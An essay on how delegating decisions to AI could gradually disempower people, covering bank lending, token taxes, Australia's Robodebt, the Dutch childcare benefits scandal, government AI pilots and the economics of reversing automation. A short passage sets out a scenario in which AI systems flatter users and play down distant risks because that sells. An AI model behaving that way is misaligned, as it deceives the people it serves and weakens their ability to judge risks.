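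Davidson answers that the players would meet again. If the banks face the same choice every year, each can promise to keep review for as long as the other does. A bank that drops review then gains $2 million once and loses $2 million in every later year. Keeping review is worthwhile if the bank values a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today. Davidson thinks this kind of cooperation would be fairly easy among a few governments and AI companies, especially with AI to help them negotiate. It would be harder among 500 banks, because they cannot see each other's procedures and competition law may forbid such a deal. A regulator could require all 500 to keep human review, but it would have to withstand their lobbying, and banks in other countries might not face the same rule.

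An AI system that serves faithfully also leaves out anyone it doesn't work for. The bank's lending agent serves the bank. A baker may have her own agent that finds her a better lender or drafts a complaint, but it can't make the bank need her. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares people in her position to monkeys in a forest beside a city, some of whom have sincere human representatives. Everything that matters to the forest's future happens among the humans in the city, and the monkeys can't tell whether their representatives are doing well.

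People may also not want the truth. Davidson describes a scenario that would defeat his own objection, in which users prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, companies supply what sells, and people who ask for honest warnings become a shrinking minority. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, which makes this scenario a little more plausible. Davidson still guesses that a world where alignment is solved and everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

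### Whether one loss leads to another

According to the fourth premise, the influence that companies, governments and the public have on one another can do harm as easily as good. People usually expect governments to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. A bank that profited from dismissing its officers could pay for lobbying against a human review rule and for advertising that made such rules look old-fashioned. If it succeeded, it would have even more money for the next campaign.

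Culture matters here because it affects what people ask for. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an ideology that ruined its followers would always eventually run out of them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading harmful ideas without human followers. Davidson agrees that this limit would disappear but thinks people would still limit harmful culture as customers, because they would pay for most culture and avoid copying those it visibly harmed. That might protect people against an obvious addiction. It would help less against a belief that makes people successful for now, such as the belief that sensible managers leave decisions to AI.

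In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He points out that people interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes reject it because they feel pushed. Societies would therefore not slide towards disempowerment without serious conflict, and the trend could branch, stall or reverse. He adds that people may react as strongly to AI they expect as to AI they already have, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

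Voters have stopped technologies that some powerful interests wanted. Duvenaud says people get little say when governments think the stakes are high, and gives the example that nobody ever had a referendum on building nuclear weapons. The Swiss did vote on banning nuclear weapons in 1962, and rejected the ban. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990. It has since bought electricity from its neighbours, including France, which has many reactors. Refusing nuclear power cost Italy money but did not ruin the country.

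Jedlička shows that the scenario is incomplete, but he does not estimate how strong resistance would be. Resistance would also lose some of its traditional tools, since a general strike achieves little if machines do the work, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grow. Duvenaud thinks resistance might even speed up the loss of freedom. If 30 or 40 percent of people were unemployed and had plenty of time to block roads, governments might restrict protest to keep functioning, and they would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

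### Redistribution and token taxes

Governments could tax the profits or use of AI and give the money to people who have lost their wages. Myerson would spend it on education, because if AI lowers what human intelligence earns, people will have less reason to pay for their own training and firms will have less reason to train them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes raising the money with a token tax, a percentage added to what an AI company charges for tokens, which the company would owe to the government. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models.

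Such a tax could replace some of the revenue that governments now get from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly the taxable amount of work shrinks as tax rates rise, the maximum is

s / (1 + ε·s)

If we set ε at 1 for illustration, the maximum is 37.5 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent. If the labour share fell to 9 percent, as in one of the earlier examples of AI growth, the maximum would be about 8 percent of GDP.

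A government can collect token taxes where people use the AI, so a country without AI companies would still get revenue. The taxes may also be hard to evade, because most models run in large data centres whose operators already record how customers use them. An operator would first check the token count from the model's outputs alone. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort inspect the model directly. But people who run AI on their own hardware would escape these checks, and a country with powerful AI companies might use its influence to block the tax.

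Irwin, Wu and Barez want to tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging firms from investing in AI. A consumer who asks a chatbot for recipes would pay the tax, but the bank, which uses AI to produce loans, would not. The tax would therefore barely change the bank's incentive to replace officers with software, although the paper presents robot taxes in general as a way to remove that kind of incentive.

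A 10 percent tax on business use would not replace much revenue either. Suppose a loan officer earns $60,000 and the government collects $15,000 in taxes on her wages. If the bank replaces her with $5,000 worth of tokens, the tax raises $500. The government would need a 300 percent rate to recover the full $15,000. The $55,000 that the bank saves becomes profit or cheaper loans, so taxes on profits and spending would probably have to replace most of the lost revenue.

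Even generous redistribution might not restore people's influence. A government that lives on taxes needs its citizens to be productive and willing to pay. Once citizens live on government payments instead, the government can threaten to cut them off. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since it would replace people's dependence on an economy that no longer needs them with total dependence on a state that doesn't need them either. Duvenaud adds that people who share a fixed sum have reason to resent each other's demands, whereas a neighbour who earns her own living takes nothing from them.

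Oil states show what such dependence can look like. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies for their citizens, who have little say in how the country is run. Irwin, Wu and Barez write that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Poverty is not the main danger of this arrangement as long as the money lasts and the rulers choose to share it.

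Alaska has tried something similar within a democracy. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, lives largely on oil revenue and investments, and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend to about half the amount set by the usual formula, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election, and Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full payment. Recipients kept enough explicit control to punish a politician, but they had no legal right to the money, and Dunleavy could not get the legislature to pay the full amount every year.

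Alaskans also still work, and the rest of the United States still needs workers, so Alaska is closer to the pensioners' case than to a fully automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes and limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around such rules the more money they cost, and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without AI, and AI delegates to argue for people who could not otherwise keep up. These measures would strengthen explicit control, which people would have to rely on much more if institutions no longer needed their work.

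## Automated decisions in government and how they were undone

People explicitly control governments through the law as well as the vote. Courts can overturn what officials do, and ombudsmen and legislators can demand explanations. In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands both used automated systems that wrongly put tens or hundreds of thousands of people in debt, and in both countries these checks failed for years before they worked. Both systems were far simpler than a modern AI agent. Australia's Robodebt did basic arithmetic, and the Dutch system gave benefit claims a risk score.

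Someone refused a loan by one bank can apply to another, but an unemployed person can't claim benefits from a rival welfare office. The office loses no customers if it treats her badly, and it may be able to take money from her tax refund without suing her first. Democracies therefore give officials duties that banks mostly don't have. Officials may do only what the law allows and normally have to give reasons, and people can challenge their decisions before a tribunal or court. But these protections do little for someone who can't find out how the office reached its decision.

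### Robodebt

Australia calculates income support by the fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had reported with yearly totals from the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year.

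Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of Australia's tax year, for a total of $26,000. She then stops work to study, and from January she claims a student benefit of $500 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. The software spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, the software calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight and was overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but the software raises a debt of $5,200, and a 10 percent penalty brings it to $5,720.

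The benefit rates here are invented, but this is roughly what happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, found that only about 5 percent of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit, and under 3 percent of those on youth payments, had a stable income over the year.

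The department had matched data with the tax office before, but people used to investigate the mismatches. According to the overview of the official inquiry (a Royal Commission), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people responded. When people did not respond, the department used averaged income to calculate the debt.

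The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Some recipients killed themselves, and the court has since accepted that many documented deaths are connected to the debts.

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards omitted averaging and falsely stated that the way officials calculated payments would stay the same. Cabinet had formal authority over the scheme, but the officials who wrote the proposal had agenda control, which did not depend on software.

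By January 2017, the press was running many stories about wrong debts, and the main welfare organisation had explained the error to the minister. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, accepted the departments' assurances and reported that April that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then cited the report against their critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging income did not prove that they were owed. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. Few people noticed, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the departments left the advice as a draft.

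Two recipients forced the government to stop by going to the Federal Court. The department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But her case led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled the other recipient's case, Amato's, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts from tax data alone, about five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the public outcry.

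Compensating the victims has taken longer still. The government promised refunds in May 2020 and agreed to a $112 million settlement that November. The judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that supported a stronger claim. Beach (2026) approved another $475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. On the evidence before the court, people who choose a fixed payment should have it by February 2027, and those who want an individual assessment should have theirs by July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the date for the payments, which looks optimistic.

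SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. If the figure was calculated this way, about $1 billion of it is money that the government demanded but never collected. Even so, the programme lost a good deal of money when it was supposed to save it.

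### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the administration used a self-learning statistical model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the claims with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the parent had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

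An official therefore handled the claim after it was scored. But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials got no explanation of why a claim had scored high. They could ask for documents and stop payments. Under the rules they applied, a parent who could not show that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs usually lost the benefit for the whole year. If she had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own share, she could have to repay the full €10,000.

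Officials also picked targets without the model. In 2014 a team looking for organised fraud stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, without establishing that each family had done something wrong. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began contesting the decisions that year. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax administration, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. The tax administration still resisted, while journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept seeking documents.

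The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019, about five years after the Eindhoven families first objected and two years and seven months after Palmen's memo. Unlike in Australia, the court contributed to the problem before helping to fix it. The pressure to confront the scandal came mainly from journalists and legislators.

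A first parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration of the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law, according to the Dutch cabinet's response to a later inquiry. The government resigned in January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician in Australia, contrasted this with Robodebt, over which no Australian minister had lost their job. But a Dutch election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after it.

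Each parent the government recognises as a victim gets at least €30,000, and more if they can show a larger loss. Their children get between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents and was still working through the larger claims. A flat payment spares people from having to prove every loss to the government that had disbelieved them, but it pays some of them far more than they lost and others far less.

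### How much was the software's fault?

The Australian department ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015. Staff handled the cases, but if a recipient did not respond, they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt. So people following the same rule would have produced the same kind of false debt. Ministers and officials chose to average income, to make recipients disprove the result and to continue after the warnings.

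Automation made that choice possible on a huge scale. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches, which officers would have needed 43 years to review at 20,000 a year. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. The online system also introduced new errors, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. And it removed most of the officers who might have phoned a student, learned that she had stopped work in December and closed the file.

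One can divide the Dutch case in a similar way. If the tax administration had picked claims at random, foreign parents would not have faced extra checks, but a parent with a €200 shortfall could still have lost €10,000. If it had kept the model and asked only for the €200, the discrimination would have remained but far fewer families would have been ruined. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the second parliamentary inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, blamed all three branches of the state, which had been working in a hardened political and social climate. The broadcaster EO reported that the inquiry also held the lower house jointly responsible because it had passed bad laws. When the house received the findings, it heard in a speech that nobody had acted on the warning signs (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

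These cases are also a small test of whether legal rights can protect people with little leverage. Neither government depended much on the people it was pursuing, many of whom were poor. Legal rights did eventually protect them, which is somewhat reassuring if governments stop needing their citizens' work or taxes. But the protection came very slowly, and a debt collector may have emptied someone's account before it arrived.

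### What governments delegate now

Governments let software make binding decisions long before ChatGPT. Since 2017, German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions if another law permits them and the official would have no discretion. Australian social security law treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as the department head's own. Much of the newer AI has less authority than these systems, although it is described in more ambitious terms.

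In September 2025, Ukraine launched Diia.AI, which it called a national AI agent. Citizens can request an income certificate in a chat, and the system issues it. This delegates work to AI, but the certificate only reports what the state already has on record, so there is little to decide. In January 2026, the British government announced a pilot with Anthropic for an assistant that would guide job seekers through public services. The assistant would advise people about benefits rather than grant them, but bad advice could still stop someone from applying.

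AI has more room for influence when it drafts rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a "regulatory intelligence office" to propose changes to laws with AI, and said this could make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. In both countries, people still decide whether to enact the text. But a draft determines which exceptions exist and which problems the rule ignores, and an official who edits it may never think of the alternatives. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and defend the final version in court, so outsiders have a chance to spot what the drafter missed.

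Courts in some American states have used risk scores for years. COMPAS, a commercial program, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes the use of COMPAS as delegating a life-altering judgement to software whose method the public can't inspect, which slightly overstates the software's legal role. Even so, a judge may find it hard to disregard a "high risk" label.

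In July 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later explained that staff members had used generative AI to draft the rulings. No court had given AI any authority, and the judges had issued the rulings as their own. Lawyers for the parties found the mistakes.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with him. The government did not explain at the time how humans would oversee Diella. To show that authority had moved in practice,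 the government would have to publish which tenders Diella decided, what criteria it used, and who could overrule it. If Diella did choose the winners, whoever set those criteria would have considerable control over public contracts, and bidders could try to bribe that person.

### Institutions that work only on paper

AI could weaken public institutions without taking over any of their powers. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that the effort of writing a comment on a proposed law, filing an appeal or requesting public records has kept the number of submissions down to what officials can read. AI removes most of that effort, but officials still have to respond. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections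 to finding documents.

Suppose an agency gets 1,000 comments on a rule and spends ten minutes on each, or 167 hours in total. If AI helps people send 100,000 different and plausible comments, reading them at the same pace would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. The agency can skim, restrict who may comment, or use its own AI to sort the comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the sorting system then determines who gets heard. They also note that each sender has reason to submit more to get noticed, which worsens the congestion for everyone.

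In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, a British government AI tool, to group more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials checked the results. That use seems harmless on its own. But if AI drafts a rule, writes most of the comments and summarises them for the official who signs it, the agency could complete every legal step without anyone having thought hard about the rule. This could happen without any of the AI systems malfunctioning or pursuing its own goals.

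But floods of comments are older than today's AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The commission went ahead with its decision on schedule. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, caution that people also expected AI-generated content to bring down democracies, but it has so far been more or less irrelevant compared with the other threats they face. Robodebt also fits poorly with a simple version of the hollowing-out argument. The ombudsman and the tribunal kept all their powers but failed to stop the scheme because officials misled the ombudsman and ignored the tribunal.

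### AI on the citizen's side

Lazar and Cuéllar think AI agents could weaken democracy but could also strengthen it if people design them to do so. Such agents might have helped with Robodebt, where the debt notices did not explain the calculation and people needed confidence and some understanding of the error to appeal. An assistant could have compared the notice with the student's payslips, spotted the averaging in seconds and drafted her appeal.

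If a tenth of the 433,000 people had appealed, the tribunal would have received 43,300 genuine appeals, nearly all raising the same question. That many cases might look like the overload that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear, but a tribunal that could group them and publish one binding answer might have ended the scheme in 2017. A limit on appeals, or software that filtered out repetitive ones, would have hidden the pattern.

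The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make such help more useful. It wanted the tribunal's replacement to publish important first-level decisions on social security. It also asked the government to consider laws requiring agencies that automate decisions to say so in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and release their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government was also asked to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decision-making. Publishing the rule would have exposed Robodebt quickly, because it relied on simple division that anyone could check. Publication would reveal much less about a large language model, because experts have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

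The Stimson Center cites Taiwan, where people debate policy on the vTaiwan platform and agencies respond, and Estonia, where citizens can see nearly all government documents and use them to contest decisions. It doubts either model would transfer easily to the United States, because both countries are small, fairly homogeneous and face outside threats. The benefits also depend on officials having to respond. In Australia, the tribunal gave recipients the right answer several times, but the department disregarded it.

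AI could also help legislators and auditors, who usually have far fewer staff than the ministries they watch. Auditors at Brazil's federal audit court, which assists Congress, use a program called Alice to scan government tenders for signs of irregularity, then decide which to investigate. Diella also deals with public contracts, but it is under the authority of the head of the government that awards them, whereas the auditors who use Alice are there to find government wrongdoing. An Australian Senate committee criticised Robodebt while it was running, and ministers responded by citing the Ombudsman's report. With AI, the senators could have recalculated thousands of debts in an afternoon if they had had the files. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government because it had the legal power to demand them.

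## Whether delegated decisions can be taken back

It took about five years to make the Australian government end Robodebt, but ending it was technically simple because staff only had to stop treating averaged income as proof of a debt. The bank's directors, by contrast, might agree unanimously to take lending back from the AI agent and then find that none of the bank's staff can judge a loan.

A delegated decision is reversible if people could take it back and would accept what that required. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change in society practically irreversible only if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. By that much stricter definition, hardly any single firm's delegation is irreversible, because a determined government could pay to rebuild one bank's lending department. The bank's directors would want to know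 whether the bank could rebuild it alone, which depends on four separate questions.

### Four tests

1. Can people switch the system off?
2. Can the organisation do the work without it?
3. Can it afford to, while its rivals keep using AI?
4. Do the people who want to go back have the power to order it?

The directors could stop the lending agent this afternoon by cancelling its access to the bank's accounts, but they would still have to honour the offers it made this morning. Another 400 applications arrive tomorrow. If each takes 12 minutes to review, the bank needs ten officers who can judge them. If it has three, it can handle only 120 that day.

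Suppose the bank has kept all ten officers. Its loans now cost more to make than its rivals' loans, so it charges half a percentage point more. Safe borrowers leave first because they can easily get credit elsewhere, while firms that other banks' software has refused keep applying. The bank's business could end up smaller and riskier even if its officers are excellent.

Even if human lending cost no more, the people who want to return to it may not have the power to decide. A baker whose loan application the AI agent refused has no vote on the bank's board. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology researchers and executives asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Most of them did not run a lab, and although the labs could easily have paused, a 2024 article in Business & Finance reported no discernible pause.

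An organisation can also pass a later test while failing an earlier one. A regulator might have every legal power to order a bank to return lending decisions to people, even though the bank has no loan officers left. Evidence that an organisation passes one test therefore doesn't show that it passes another. The bank might, however, regain control without restoring its old department, by using a smaller team that works quite differently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a civilisation could recover without reproducing its former institutions.

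### When going back stops paying

Suppose the agent saves the bank $2 million a year in staff costs but makes errors that cost it $3 million a year. Going back to human loan officers would save the bank $1 million a year, or $5 million over five years. Rebuilding the department would cost $1 million, plus $1.5 million for each year since the bank delegated the work. The cost rises because former officers retire or take other jobs, and the bank's forms and procedures change to suit the software.

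| Years since delegation | Cost of rebuilding | Net gain from going back, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 1 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 3 | $5.5 million | –$0.5 million |
| 5 | $8.5 million | –$3.5 million |

Going back would cost the bank as much as keeping the system when 1 + 1.5t = 5, which is after two years and eight months. The bank should go back if it can do so before then. After that, going back would cost more than the system loses, so the bank should keep it.

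Nothing noticeable happens on the day it stops being practical to take decisions back from an AI agent. If a bad loan takes two years to fail, the directors have about eight months to see the losses, trace them to the agent and act, so a year-long inquiry would finish too late.

The deadline depends on the assumptions. Directors who looked ten years ahead would count a gain of $10 million and could profitably return to human decisions for up to six years. If most of the errors came from loans to new firms, the bank could return only those loans to people, which would require fewer officers. It might also fix or replace the software. Rebuilding costs may also rise less steeply, since the evidence that experts lose their skills is mixed.

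If customers bear the cost of the errors instead, the bank keeps the whole $2 million annual saving, so going back would cost it $10 million over five years plus the cost of rebuilding. The bank never has a private reason to go back, even on the first day, although doing so would leave the bank and its customers together $1 million a year better off before rebuilding costs.

Liability can give the bank a reason to go back, but only if it covers most of the harm. The bank saves money by going back only if it bears more than two thirds of the $3 million. If it bears 80 percent, it saves $400,000 a year, or $2 million over five years, and going back is no longer profitable after eight months. That deadline is two years earlier than it would be if the bank also bore the fifth of the harm left with customers.

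### Firms that changed their minds

Economics gives several reasons to expect firms to correct such mistakes. A firm that loses money on automation can abandon it. If automation has made experts scarce, their pay rises and more people train. Richard Freeman found in the 1970s that American students' interest in engineering followed starting salaries, but the new graduates arrived years later, often after the shortage had become a surplus. If firms adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most can watch what happens to the first few adopters.

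Firms have many disappointing AI projects they could abandon. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. But 64 percent of the executives said the risk of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Firms that adopt AI because their rivals have it may keep it for the same reason.

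The most famous case of a firm giving work back to people is Klarna, the payments company that began recruiting for customer service again in 2025. The reversal was small. When it made the news, Klarna had two new freelance agents, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and still did not replace most employees who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the chief executive hoped such freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already used through contractors. So people had been answering many of Klarna's customers all along, and the new recruiting was partly a move from contractors' agents to freelancers.

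AI's share of the work has not obviously shrunk since then. According to CXM (2025), Klarna said in November 2025 that its assistant did the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60 million. Klarna also reported that its headcount had fallen 49 percent since late 2022. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the chief executive expected the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs. About 20 percent of employees leave each year, so Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it hired no one. Relying on departures is gentler than layoffs, but it gives the company little control over which knowledge it loses.

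Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster and more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the national workplace tribunal and said that calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. It did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot, and in the same month it announced a partnership with OpenAI.

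The bank could easily reverse its decision because the 45 people were still there. Unlike the bank's customers, they also had a union that could force the bank to defend its figures. McDonald's likewise found it easy to end a three-year trial of AI at its drive-throughs because people were still taking orders at most of its restaurants.

All three firms used AI for work that people can learn in weeks, and dissatisfied customers complained immediately. These cases are good evidence that firms correct obvious mistakes while they still have staff, though none of the three gave up on AI. They are much weaker evidence about lending, where errors take years to appear and training takes even longer.

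### Why going back gets harder

Money already spent should not itself affect a decision, but spending it can change what the alternatives cost from then on. Suppose a human lending department costs $10 million over five years, while an AI system costs $6 million to install and $5 million to run over the same period. The bank should keep its people, who are $1 million cheaper. But if it buys the system anyway, running the AI will cost $5 million, while returning to people will cost $10 million plus the cost of rebuilding the department, so the bank should keep the AI even though buying it was a mistake.

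Other firms' choices can have a similar effect, which economists call lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that typists learned the keyboard layout that employers had and employers bought the layout that typists knew, so an early accident determined which layout everyone used. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) modeled this idea.

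Arthur's model might apply to banks choosing between AI and human lending. Suppose some banks naturally prefer AI lending and others human lending, and each gains $100,000 a year from using the method it prefers. Each bank that picks a method also makes it worth $2,000 a year more to the rest, because suppliers, training courses and regulators adapt to it. Once AI lending leads by more than 50 banks, every later bank chooses it, including those that would otherwise prefer human lending. If the two kinds of bank choose in random order, chance decides which method gets that lead, and it may be the one that would have served banks less well in the long run.

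Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Much of the evidence for a better keyboard came from a 1944 US Navy test of August Dvorak's layout. They found the test badly designed and thought Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A more careful government study in 1956 did not support retraining typists. They also argued that if people are stuck with something much worse than the alternative, somebody can make money by helping them switch, for instance by paying for the retraining.

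This objection works well against some kinds of lock-in at the bank. If software wrongly refuses loans to bakers who would repay them, a rival with better human judgement could profit by lending to those bakers. But a lender earns nothing by preventing harm to people who are not its customers, such as the flour merchant whom a failed bakery never pays. A general loss of human control would be this kind of harm, because no lender could charge society for preventing it.

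Human ability may also decline before the automation arrives. Suppose training as an underwriter costs $100,000 and adds $400,000 to a person's later earnings. A student who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that software will take the job before she qualifies expects to gain only $80,000, which is less than the training costs, so she chooses another career. If many students do the same, banks may have to automate because they can't find underwriters, even if the software is mediocre. A serious shortage might well raise the gain in earnings above $500,000, which would make training worthwhile again, but if training takes ten years, banks would have to wait that long for new underwriters.

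*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a similar argument about governments. Each visible crisis takes analysts and money from long-term work, until rebuilding human expertise has to compete for funds with AI that already does the job. A government could rebuild that expertise in theory but would never find it worthwhile. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from equations, not observations of any government, so we can't use them to predict how much time a real one has.

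Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the broadest version of the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. They predict an "irreversible entanglement" in which people have lost the skills to take over from AI and can't remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to push people out of decisions. They add that AI-run operations become too fast and complex to manage without more AI, and that armed forces can't give up AI because rivals would outmatch them.

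The passage supports this with reasoning about competition and an analogy to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense losses. It gives no data on what anyone has lost by removing AI. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because people can depend on a grid and still control how it runs. Italy, for example, closed its nuclear plants without losing its electricity supply. Similarly, a bank that could never again operate without software might still choose which software to use and what it may decide. But unlike a grid, that software might decide who gets a loan, and controlling it would require people who can judge such decisions.

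Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what people would lose when the machines stopped, so better ways to shut them down would not resolve the concern. They don't claim that the machines would be impossible to stop, and their own strategy relies on states being able to sabotage one another's AI projects fairly easily.

### Deciding before the harms are known

If delegation may become impossible to reverse, it can make sense to wait even when delegating looks profitable. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but one who builds can't restore the wilderness. The expected return from building therefore has to be more than just positive. It has to be large enough to make up for the lost chance to act on whatever people learn later, even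 for someone who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose that delegating all its lending to the software would earn the bank an extra $3 million in the first period. In the second, it would earn another $10 million if the software is sound or lose $8 million if it is flawed, with equal probability. If the bank can't reverse the decision, delegating now is worth 3 + 5 – 4, or $4 million on average. If it waits and learns whether the software is sound before the second period, it gives up the first $3 million but delegates only if the software is sound, which is worth $5 million on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though delegating now would also be profitable on average.

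The result changes if the bank can learn about the software only by using it. The bank then learns nothing by waiting, and delegating in the second period is worth just $1 million. It does better to start by delegating a tenth of its loans. This earns $0.3 million at first, and if the software is flawed, the bank is stuck with only a tenth of the $8 million loss.

| The bank's choice | Expected value if time alone reveals flaws | Expected value if only use reveals them |
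|---|---|---|
| Delegate everything now | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Start with a tenth | $4.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Wait | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |

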